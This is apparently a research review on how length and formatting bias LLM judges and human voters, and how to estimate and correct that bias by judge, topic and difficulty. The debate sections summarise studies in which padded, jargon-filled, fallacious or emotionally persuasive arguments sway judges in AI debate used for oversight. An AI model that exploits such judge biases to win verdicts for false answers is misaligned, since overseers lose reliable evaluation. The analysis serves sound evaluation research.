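All five judges have their lowest score on creative writing, and this shared pattern has better support than any single cell. If the order of topics were random and the judges independent, all five would have the same lowest topic about once in 625 tries. The average score is 0.06 on creative writing and 0.65 on the other four topics. The standard error of that difference is at most 0.14 if the judges' choices on a question are unrelated, but could reach 0.32 if they all react to each question in the same way. The true standard error is probably between the two, so the drop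 is likely to be real, although it is based on ten creative writing questions.

There is no sign of an interaction between judge and topic. Adding each judge's average to each topic's departure from the overall average reproduces every cell to within 0.33, about the standard error of one cell. However, a test of this size could detect only a very large interaction. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two topics for one judge could take about 400 questions per topic.

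### Whether structure helps in technical answers

Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability on technical questions, where headings, lists and code blocks have more to organise. Soumik still calls the overall preference a bias, because the two human readers favoured Markdown much less than most of the judges did. Structure could help in mathematics and the judges could still overvalue it.

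Two answers with the same content can still differ in how easy they are to read, so matching content can't settle whether a preference for Markdown is bias. Comparing the judge models with people on each topic would help more. If people also favoured Markdown on technical questions but not on stories, only the amount by which the judge models' rate exceeded the human rate would count as bias. Soumik gives the human rate for all topics together, and splitting his 30 pairs by topic would leave only about six for each.

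Research on learning gives some support to the idea that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved retention and understanding on average. But those studies used teaching materials, and readers of chatbot answers may have other aims.

A consistent judge would choose the more readable version every time, even if it were only slightly better, so a score of +1.00 doesn't show that a judge overvalues Markdown. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the worse answer has the attractive formatting. Repeating that test for each topic would show where judges overvalue structure.

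### Formatting and length in human votes

Human voters also respond to formatting differently from task to task. Zilinskas and colleagues used keyword rules on the opening prompt to sort the French votes by task, then fitted the formatting coefficients separately for each task. The table shows how the odds of winning changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

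| Task | Votes | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

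The pooled coefficient for code blocks is close to zero (+0.8%), but code blocks helped on coding tasks and hurt on writing tasks. The interval for coding tasks is entirely above zero and the interval for writing tasks is entirely below it, so the two effects differ by roughly 2.6 standard errors or more. The direction of the difference was also predictable, which makes it more credible than a contrast picked from the table afterwards.

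Across nine tasks and five formatting features, 17 of the 45 intervals exclude zero, compared with about two expected by chance. This is good evidence that formatting matters within tasks, but Zilinskas and colleagues don't test whether the tasks differ from one another. They also haven't validated the keyword rules used to sort the prompts. These rules leave about a third of prompts unsorted, and sorting errors would tend to hide real differences. By subject, the effect of bold text ranged from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government. It was positive in all 14 subjects, though three of the intervals include zero.

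They did test one contrast with a correction for multiple comparisons. Bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% after a longer conversation. This gap remained when each topic had its own formatting coefficients. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) models Arena votes by representing each prompt as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, instead of assigning it to a fixed category. The model's coefficients depend on those numbers. In this preliminary draft, bold text, tables and lists add most to an answer's appeal when people seek information or practical guidance. This agrees with the French votes, where bold text had its largest effect on advice and summaries. Caoui also finds that complex language helps in mathematics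 and coding but hurts in most requests for practical guidance.

The clearest comparison of length effects by question type comes from votes on models that can search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the prompts by intent. The length coefficient was positive and significant for every intent. It was smallest for factual lookups, such as asking who invented something, at 0.156, compared with 0.334 over all votes.

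Factual lookups made up 19.3% of prompts, or roughly 2,400 of the votes. A coefficient from that many votes has a standard error of around 0.04, so a gap of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the unit used to measure length. If the length difference is relative, as in the LMSYS formula, one unit covers fewer words when answers are short, and answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis. Still, the result suggests that the overall coefficient overcorrects on factual lookups. The gap is also a measure of the difference that later led Arena to suspend style control on its search board.

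*SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on questions about scientific literature, found a length coefficient of 0.141. The number of citations had a much smaller effect than in Search Arena (0.039 against 0.209). The type of question is only one possible reason for the difference, because the two also have different voters and models, and SciArena puts all answers into a standard format.

Arena does not appear to have published numerical style coefficients for coding, mathematics, creative writing or expert prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* charts coefficients by category, but its text does not give the values. Li and colleagues repeated their ranking comparison on Arena's hard prompts, which shows how models' rankings change under style control but not how strongly style affects the votes.

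The data that LMArena released with the chart include style counts and category labels, so anyone can use them to estimate most of these coefficients. About 8,000 of the votes concern mathematics and about 16,000 concern creative writing. After ties are removed, enough votes remain for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 between the two categories' length coefficients.

### Length-sensitive and length-neutral queries

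In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, a paper on reward models, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that removing the effect of length from all questions will lose information if some of them call for long answers. They call a query length-sensitive if people typically want a longer, more detailed answer, as with "Explain to me like I'm five", and length-neutral if people want a direct one, as when asking what gives garlic its spice.

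Their method gives an answer y to a prompt x the reward

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x)·ℓ(x, y)

Here q is a quality score that training keeps nearly uncorrelated with length, ℓ is a length score that training ties closely to length, and g is a weight that the model predicts from the prompt alone. In effect, g lets the length coefficient vary by question, so questions don't need to be sorted into categories.

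They compared this with two methods that suppress the effect of length for every query. One balances the training data so that length differences are symmetric, and the other, Odin, learns a separate length score and discards it. They measured accuracy as agreement with human choices on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons of answers to open questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
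|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Weight predicted from the prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Suppressing length uniformly lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with balanced data and by 4.3 points with Odin. The adaptive method avoided this loss but was not consistently more accurate than a model with no correction. With two other base models, its accuracy was 0.3 and 1.2 points lower than without correction, but 2 to 5 points higher than with the uniform methods.

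The last two columns are weaker evidence than they look, because Bu and colleagues label the data by outcome. A comparison counts as length-sensitive if people chose the longer answer and as length-neutral if they chose the shorter one, so the same question could fall into either group depending on the two answers. Any method that reduces the reward for length will tend to make more errors in the first group and fewer in the second, even if all questions call for the same length. Accuracy also treats the human choices as correct, so a method may lose some points because it no longer matches people's bias, not because it judges quality worse.

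In a further test, Bu and colleagues used four categories, fixed in advance: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and took the difference in a reward model's accuracy as its reliance on length. The adaptive model's reliance followed the correlation between length and human ratings across categories more closely than the other models' did. This supports a length coefficient that varies with the question, although the test covered only four categories and the human correlation itself reflects both quality and bias.

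### Two predictions about difficulty

Difficulty is separate from subject, since mathematics and creative writing both include easy and hard questions. One prediction is that judges rely more on length and layout when they can't check an answer, such as a proof they can't follow. A competing prediction is that hard questions need longer answers, so a judge that favors longer answers to them is rewarding completeness.

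Both predict a larger length coefficient on hard questions, so we can't tell them apart from ordinary votes. PRISM's larger length effect after long prompts, for example, fits either. The benefit of extra length also levels off. In the French votes, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. If hard questions attract long answers, their length coefficient could look small even when judges rely heavily on style.

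A better test uses pairs with a known correct answer at several levels of difficulty, with the correct answer longer in half of them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. If judges rely more on style when they can't check an answer, this difference should grow with difficulty. If hard questions merely need longer answers, the correct answer will more often be the longer one in a natural sample, but the judge's response to length need not change with difficulty.

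The effect of style should be measured in log-odds, because in percentage points it grows with difficulty even if the style coefficient is constant. Suppose being longer adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge picks an answer. On easy questions, where being correct adds 2.0, the judge is right 92% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 83% when it is shorter. On hard questions, where being correct adds only 0.2, the judge is right 65% and 45% of the time. The gap rises from 9 to 20 points even though the same length coefficient applies to both sets of questions.

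No published study appears to have crossed style with difficulty in this way. The nearest human evidence comes from Arena's mathematics prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to mark the answers and kept 2,143 prompts on which the two agreed. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time, and they made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as taxes and discounts. These results fit the idea that voters struggle when answers are hard to check, but they don't show that style misled the voters.

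When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. This may not mean much, since they also picked one in 79% of comparisons where the prompt was only a greeting. Conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%) were about equally common among the winning answers, so voters did not consistently favour length. Jung and colleagues have about 490 pairs with one correct answer. If the correct answer is the longer one in about half of these pairs, comparing that half with the rest would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference in accuracy.

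Citations are a presentation feature that readers can check but often may not. In the Search Arena votes, citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that simply having citations influences voters. This is consistent with voters relying on style when checking takes effort, though the researchers did not compare easy questions with hard ones.

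Weaker judge models are more sensitive to padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar and found that the bias score for a fixed padding text was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But the share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places was also higher for Qwen3-1.7B, at 32% compared with 12% to 15%, so weaker judges are less stable in general. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, extra length changed 16 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 for GPT-4o and between 0 and 3 for five judges from 2026. To find any effect of difficulty on length bias in current judges, a test may therefore need questions near the limit of the judges' ability.

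Studies of other biases give mixed results. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation changed judge models' verdicts most on ambiguous items and had no detectable effect on clearly negative ones. However, a constant shift in log-odds across all items would produce much the same pattern. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a false consensus lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 2 points on two reasoning benchmarks but by only about 1.2 points on a group that included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, so reliance on such cues evidently doesn't always rise with difficulty.

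Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, compared levels of difficulty when testing judges of computer code and found that the effects of presentation cues depended on the level. However, they put the cues in the judge's instructions and left the code unchanged, so their results don't show whether difficulty changes the effect of an answer's style. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts changed 23.6% of the time for hard questions and 2.9% for easy ones, but it defines hard questions as those with unstable verdicts. A useful measure of difficulty has to be independent of the judge's verdicts, such as the share of models that answer the question correctly.

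*JudgeBench* (2024) would be a good starting point for the missing test. It has 350 difficult pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct and incorrect answers have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens). Researchers could pad the correct answer in one version of each pair and the incorrect answer in another, then do the same with easier pairs. Correct and incorrect answers would be padded equally often, so if padding affected the judge's verdicts differently on hard and easy pairs, the reason could not be that hard questions need longer answers.

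## Measuring style effects in debates, by judge, audience and topic

A debate topic, unlike an ordinary question, can often predict which side wins, because judges may already agree with one side, or one side may be true and therefore easier to defend. An analyst estimating a style coefficient from debates has to separate the effect of style from these advantages.

### Sides, replies and shared topics

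For judge j and topic t, the regression becomes

P(side A wins) = σ(δ_t + β_A − β_B + (γ + u_j + v_t)·z)

where δ_t is side A's advantage on that topic and v_t is the topic's departure from the average length coefficient γ. The other terms have the same meaning as in the regression for question categories, with debaters in place of models. If the popular side of a topic is always the longer one, the regression can't tell δ_t from v_t·z. Each side therefore has to be the longer one about equally often on every topic.

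The length of a speech also depends partly on the opponent, since a debater who faces several good objections may write more to answer them. Long speeches would then tend to come from debaters who are struggling, and the regression would understate any preference judges have for length. Experimenters can avoid this by lengthening one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged, but then the opponent never responds to the added material.

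Verdicts on the same topic are not independent. Suppose the length coefficient varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the length gap is always one unit. An analyst who treats 400 verdicts as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.10 for the average coefficient. The true standard error is 0.11 if the verdicts cover 100 topics and 0.22 if they cover only four. More verdicts on the same four topics can't reduce it below 0.20.

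Shared transcripts cause the same problem. If ten judges read one debate in which the longer side happens to make a brilliant point, all ten may favour that side because of that point rather than its length. Shared transcripts still help in comparing judges, as shared pairs of answers do.

### Word limits in debates between language models

Researchers study debates between AI models as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the debate. Each debater argued for both answers, and model judges read each debate in both orders, so neither arguing for the easier answer nor appearing first gave a debater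 an overall advantage.

In early experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but their arguments also became much longer. To test the effect of length, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament over 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the debaters' ratings rose with the word count. They conclude that model judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are of lower quality.

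The tournament doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an argument three times as long has room for more evidence and is more likely to include the decisive quote. When human judges reached the wrong verdict in the main debates, the correct debater's poor choice of quotes contributed 67% of the time. If extra words mainly add evidence, they should help the correct debater more than the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues report only a combined rating for each word count, so their result can't be used to test this.

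For the main debates, they asked for 100 words per argument and rejected any argument outside 70 to 150 words. This limits how much a debater can gain from length, but it also leaves little variation for estimating a length coefficient. The original result may no longer hold for current judges. Norman and colleagues' tests outside debate suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen over the past two generations of models, but no one appears to have repeated the tournament with newer judges.

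Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a wider range of lengths. One model explained the correct answer to a factual question in neutral language, and another defended a false answer with confidence and emotion. There were no replies. A judge then chose between them and rated its confidence. Agarwal and Khanna raised the word limit from 30 to 300 in steps of 30 and measured

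Σ c_i·(1 if verdict i is wrong, otherwise 0) / Σ c_i

where c_i is the judge's confidence. This is the error rate, with confident errors counting for more. All five models they tested did best at around 90 to 120 words. Above 120, the results diverged. Mistral 7B made more confident errors again and Phi-4 stayed low, while the Llama and Granite models had risen again by 300 words.

The experiment shows how judges perform when both arguments get longer, not how much they favor the longer one. Both sides had the same limit in every debate, so there was no intended length gap from which to estimate a length coefficient. The differences between judges may come from the arguments instead, because each judge read arguments written by its own model family. Mistral may be worse at judging long arguments, or it may write more persuasive falsehoods when it has more room.

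The experiment doesn't isolate emotional style either. The false answer was always written in an emotional style and the true answer in a neutral one, so errors caused by a judge's lack of knowledge would look like effects of emotion. Confident errors were more common on science questions than on some categories of popular misconceptions, but this could reflect differences in the judges' knowledge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to use each style equally often for true and false answers and give all five judges the same texts.

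### Padding one side of a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly estimating length bias in AI debates. The researchers used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a particular bias, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. They did this for both sides of every story, so an advantage for one suspect can't be mistaken for an effect of style.

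Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The table gives the average shift towards the rewritten side.

| Change to one side | Shift in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Longer arguments | +11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Early emphasis on a favourable point (anchoring) | +9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Technical jargon | +7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Logical fallacies | +7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
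| All four combined | +8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the four is significant separately. Given that the first speaker won about 61% of the verdicts, the shift for longer arguments is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.47 (−0.03 to 1.0). This coefficient compares padded arguments with unpadded ones, so it isn't comparable with a leaderboard's coefficient for one standard deviation of length.

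The estimate probably overstates the effect of padding in general. The longer version contained an extra supporting reason, which the opponent had no chance to answer. Liu and colleagues also showed human readers only the rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

Liu and colleagues fit one length coefficient for all four stories. They have released the responses, so anyone could estimate a separate coefficient for each story, but each estimate would use only about 20 readers and have a standard error of at least 0.46. Only very large differences between stories would be detectable. Even exact values for four stories would reveal little about debates in general.

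Liu and colleagues also interpret one of their results as an effect of speaking order. Readers chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the case against the culprit may have been stronger in the first two. With only four stories, there are six ways to choose two, so a permutation test that treats the story as the unit can't give a p-value below 0.33.

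Readers who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Awareness may protect people from such tactics. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

### Results that differ by belief and domain

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied topics on which people already held strong views. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about Covid-19, to judge 121 factual claims. In some sessions two models debated the claim, and in others a single model argued for an assigned answer. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single model left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

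Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser among people with mainstream beliefs, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics. The difference between the two groups is uncertain because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The test accounted for differences between people but not between claims. Some claims are harder than others, and the 448 debates covered the same 121 claims, so the test may overstate the precision of the comparison.

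Rahman and colleagues did not vary length or formatting, so their results can't show whether either belief group was more easily swayed by style. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Even a large difference between the two topics would be weak evidence about style, because the claims, the evidence and the judges' prior knowledge also differ. Their released data may still help estimate a length coefficient for each belief group.

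In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debates concerned programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 and 15.7 points for the two pairs of models tested on logic. On code it helped one pair by 14.0 points and had no detectable effect on two others. (The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

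This looks like a difference between domains, but no pair of models was used in both, so the difference may come from the models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. They did not vary style independently of content. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' performance, but it shortened both sides' arguments, so it doesn't test length bias. Future studies could usefully test whether judges that only summarise the critic's claims are also more responsive to padding than judges that check them.

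### How audiences differ

Human audiences complicate the regression because people often favour a side before the debate begins. Durmus and Cardie studied this in 2018 and 2019 with votes from debate.org, a site where pairs of users debated in writing and other users voted. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2022) reports their findings that prior beliefs strongly affect the outcome and that agreement between voter and debater on major issues predicts the vote well. If debaters on the side that most voters already support also write longer speeches, a regression that omits prior beliefs will misattribute their wins to length, and the error will differ by topic.

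Kornilova and colleagues model audience differences with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In the simplest version, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on ability minus difficulty. Their version for persuasion is

P(argument j persuades person i) = σ(α_i·φ_j − β_j)

Here β_j is how hard the argument is for anyone to accept, α_i is the person's position on a scale that the model learns from the votes, and φ_j is how strongly the argument divides people along that scale. If α_i and φ_j have the same sign, the argument appeals to that person more than to someone at zero. Both properties of the argument are weighted sums of its measured features ψ_jk:

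φ_j = Σ w_k·ψ_jk and β_j = Σ b_k·ψ_jk

Substituting these into the first equation shows what the model implies about style. Raising feature k by one unit changes the log-odds for person i by

α_i·w_k − b_k

which is a separate style coefficient for each person. If length has w = 0.3 and b = −0.2, for example, a person with α = 1 has a length coefficient of 0.5, and a person with α = −1 has one of −0.1.

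The model is more restrictive than random slopes because each person has only one α, which controls their response to every feature. On 6,320 debates from debate.org with 1,131 voters, α mostly separated liberals from conservatives. Debaters' positions on issues such as abortion had the largest weights in φ, while style and quality measures had the largest weights in β. Style may affect most voters in similar ways, or the single dimension may have captured political differences and missed any differences in taste for long arguments that don't follow political lines. Adding a second dimension, or a random slope for length, would test this more fairly.

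Style also added little to the predictions, raising the share of outcomes predicted from 61.1% with the debaters' positions alone to 62.6%. Kornilova and colleagues treated the two sides of a debate as separate items, so the model never used the difference in length between them.

Political groups may respond differently to style. According to Kornilova and colleagues, El Baff and colleagues found in 2020 that the style of news editorials affected liberals more than conservatives. Three liberals and three conservatives, from a pool of 24 people, read each of 975 *New York Times* editorials. Because all the editorials came from one newspaper, conservatives may have been reacting to the source or the political position, which would reduce the effect of style.

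Kornilova and colleagues reanalysed these editorials and found that most readers in both groups had similar values of α, which represents how persuadable a reader is overall. For this smaller dataset they used the simpler model, σ(α_i − β_j), which gives every reader the same style coefficients. It can't detect a difference in how the two groups respond to style, so the finding doesn't contradict El Baff and colleagues.

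Personality may matter too. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured the personalities of 637 people and asked for their views on six issues, including abortion and gun control, before and after they read an argument. Some read a balanced summary, and others a factual or emotional exchange from an online forum. The two kinds of exchange changed beliefs by about the same amount on average.

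Adding personality traits improved the prediction of belief change most for emotional arguments, where the F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.56. It rose from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual arguments and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. The scores support only the weaker claim that personality helps predict who will change their mind, because they don't show which people changed their beliefs more. The factual and emotional exchanges also contained different points, so the comparison can't separate the effect of style from that of content.

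### Length coefficients by debate topic

No published study appears to have estimated a separate length or formatting coefficient for each debate topic. In PRISM, length had a larger effect in conversations on controversial subjects, but participants were rating chatbot answers, not opposing arguments.

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, came closest. They wrote or adapted 336 short arguments about 12 British policy issues, such as fracking and a sugar tax. For each side of each issue there was one argument of each of 14 types, including appeals to experts, metaphors and personal attacks. They then showed pairs of arguments to 3,317 people, who made 13,268 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model with ties estimated the strength of each argument as

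strength = δ (issue and side) + μ (type of argument) + Σ γ_k·x_k + ν

where x_k are seven features of the text and ν is whatever remains peculiar to that argument. Of the seven, only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments somewhat more persuasive. Readability, emotional language and tone had weaker or uncertain effects. Each γ is an average over all 12 issues.

The type of argument mattered much more on some issues than on others. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways, but among the weakest for extending surveillance powers. Each side of an issue had only one argument of each type, so some of this variation may come from the wording. But Blumenau and Lauderdale found that a type that worked well for one side of an issue tended to work well for the other, which suggests that some types of argument suit some issues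 better. The effect of length could vary by issue in the same way, although their results don't show that it does.

Their data could provide a first estimate if the single length coefficient γ were replaced with γ + v_t, a random slope for each issue. Each issue has about 1,100 comparisons but only 28 arguments, so one unusually good long argument could distort the coefficient for its issue. The arguments also aren't replies to one another.

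Other public datasets would allow similar estimates. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes two of them. UKPConvArg1 has 11,650 pairs of short arguments, with topic labels and readers' choices of the more convincing argument in each pair. The other, from IBM, has pairs of arguments within topics. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), a rule based only on length predicted the preferred argument fairly well in a filtered version of UKPConvArg1, but poorly in another collection whose arguments were more uniform in length. A topic whose arguments are all about equally long would likewise give a very imprecise length coefficient, even if readers strongly preferred longer arguments.

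Earlier researchers lacked enough data to separate length from topic. *Winning Arguments* (2016) studied attempts to change people's minds on a Reddit forum, using 3,456 pairs of arguments for training and 807 for testing. These were too few to control for both, so the researchers matched arguments with similar wording and separately cut them to equal length to check their other findings.

The debate.org votes are the best existing source for arguments in which speakers reply to each other. The debates that Kornilova and colleagues kept fall into six broad subjects, with about 1,000 debates per subject if they are evenly spread. The standard error of each subject's coefficient, for a length gap of one standard deviation, would be about 0.06 if all the voters in a debate always agreed, and smaller if they didn't. An analyst would still need to control for the voters' prior beliefs, and couldn't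 tell whether the longer side also had the better arguments.

A controlled experiment could address that problem by padding each side of every topic equally often, with readers checking that the padding adds no new reasons. Using more topics would give a more precise estimate of how much the effect of length varies between them, even with the same number of verdicts. Suppose the true standard deviation of the length coefficient between topics is 0.2, and researchers collect 4,000 verdicts, each on a different transcript. They would detect the variation about nine times in ten with either 50 topics or four. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation would typically run from about 0.11 to 0.30 with 50 topics, and from about 0.10 to 0.78 with four.

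The researchers could also run each debate in two versions. The first would hold the opponent's speeches fixed to measure how the judge responds to padding. The second would let the opponent reply to the padded speech, to test whether an opponent can offset this effect by pointing out that the extra words add nothing.

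## Choosing between pooled, per-judge and hierarchical correction

An analyst who finds that length coefficients differ between judges or topics still has to decide how many to estimate. Separate coefficients can capture real differences, but each is estimated from fewer verdicts, so the correction will also pick up noise in the estimates.

### Four forms of the model

For judge j and topic t, the options share one equation:

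log-odds that the first text wins = β_A − β_B + κ_j + (style coefficient)·z

Here A is the text shown first and κ_j is the judge's preference for that position. A topic can be a debate topic or a question category, and each has the extra terms described earlier. The options differ only in the style coefficient.

| Model | Style coefficient | What the fit estimates for 5 judges and 5 topics |
|---|---|---|
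| Pooled | γ | 1 coefficient |
| One per judge | γ_j | 5 coefficients |
| Interactions with topic | γ_j + v_t, or γ_jt for every combination | 9 or 25 coefficients |
| Random slopes | γ + u_j + v_t + w_jt | 1 average and 3 standard deviations |

In the random-slope model, u_j, v_t and w_jt come from normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations τ_J, τ_T and τ_JT. The fit estimates these standard deviations from the data, and they determine how far each judge, topic or combination may depart from the average.

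Standard software can fit this model. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses the R package lme4 to let each judge weight the characteristics of a paper differently. A version for pairwise verdicts would be

first_wins ~ strengths + z + (1 | judge) + (0 + z | judge) + (0 + z | topic) + (0 + z | judge:topic)

The term (1 | judge) lets the position preference vary by judge, and each term with z lets the style coefficient vary. Writing the two judge terms separately assumes a judge's position preference is unrelated to its style coefficient.

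The pooled model has the lowest variance because it uses every verdict to estimate one coefficient. Separate coefficients require no assumption about how judges are distributed, but they can't correct a judge that wasn't in the fit. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, the five judge models differ in leniency by up to 1.10 in log-odds. Subtracting each judge's own estimate reduces the resulting error to 0.06 or less, but a sixth judge would have no estimate to subtract. A random-slope model would predict that a new judge's coefficient lies near γ, give or take τ_J.

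Interaction terms work well for a few contrasts that the analyst can name in advance, such as whether code blocks help more on coding tasks than on writing tasks. Testing more contrasts requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Zilinskas and colleagues apply this correction separately to each set of interaction tests.

### Standard errors and sample sizes

Each verdict adds p(1 − p)·z² to the information about the style coefficient, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. With a standardised gap, z² averages 1. The other factor, p(1 − p), is largest at even odds, where it equals 1/4. For n verdicts, the standard error is therefore at best

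1/√(n/4) = 2/√n

or 0.2 for 100 verdicts and 0.4 for 25.

If two judges each gave half the verdicts, each judge's coefficient has a standard error of 2/√(n/2), so the difference between the two coefficients has a standard error of 4/√n, twice the pooled value. Testing whether the effect of topic differs between the judges splits the data into four cells and doubles the standard error again, to 8/√n. The table shows how many verdicts would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level.

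| Quantity | Best standard error | Total verdicts to detect 0.5 | Total verdicts to detect 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled coefficient | 2/√n | 130 | 780 |
| Difference between two judges | 4/√n | 500 | 3,100 |
| Difference between two judges in the effect of topic | 8/√n | 2,000 | 12,500 |

With real data, the analyst usually needs more verdicts than the formula implies. If one side wins 90% of the time, the standard error rises from 2/√n to 3.3/√n. If the identities of the competing models explain half the variance in the length gap, the analyst needs twice as many verdicts, because only the unexplained half helps estimate γ. Verdicts on the same prompt also tend to agree. With ten verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard error is 67% larger than the formula gives.

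Suppose five judges each give 100 independent verdicts on each of five topics, 2,500 in all. The standard error is at best 0.04 for the pooled coefficient, 0.09 for each judge's coefficient and 0.2 for the coefficient of each combination of judge and topic. These estimates are precise enough to detect moderate differences between judges, but not to correct each of the 25 combinations separately.

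A pooled coefficient is wrong for a given judge mainly because that judge differs from the average, while a coefficient estimated separately for each judge is wrong because of noise. If all judges give the same number of verdicts, the two have the same expected squared error when τ, the standard deviation of the true coefficients across judges, equals the standard error of one judge's estimate. Pooling is therefore more accurate on average if τ is below about 0.2 with 100 verdicts per judge, or below about 0.4 with 25.

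### Partial pooling

Random-slope models combine the two estimates. If μ is the common mean, a judge's partially pooled coefficient is approximately

μ + w·(raw coefficient − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

The weight w is near 1 when judges differ greatly or the judge has many verdicts, and near 0 when the judge's estimate is mostly noise. For example, a judge might have a raw coefficient of 1.2 when the common mean is 0.4.

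| Spread between judges (τ) | Verdicts from this judge | Standard error | Weight on the raw coefficient | Partially pooled coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

With the same 100 verdicts, the coefficient can be 1.15 or 0.80, depending on how much the other judges differ. Both values of τ are realistic. The fifteen coefficients that Xu and colleagues report for elaboration have a standard deviation of 0.72. Among the seven judges that recovered all the best texts without any correction, it is only 0.20. (Both figures include some sampling noise.)

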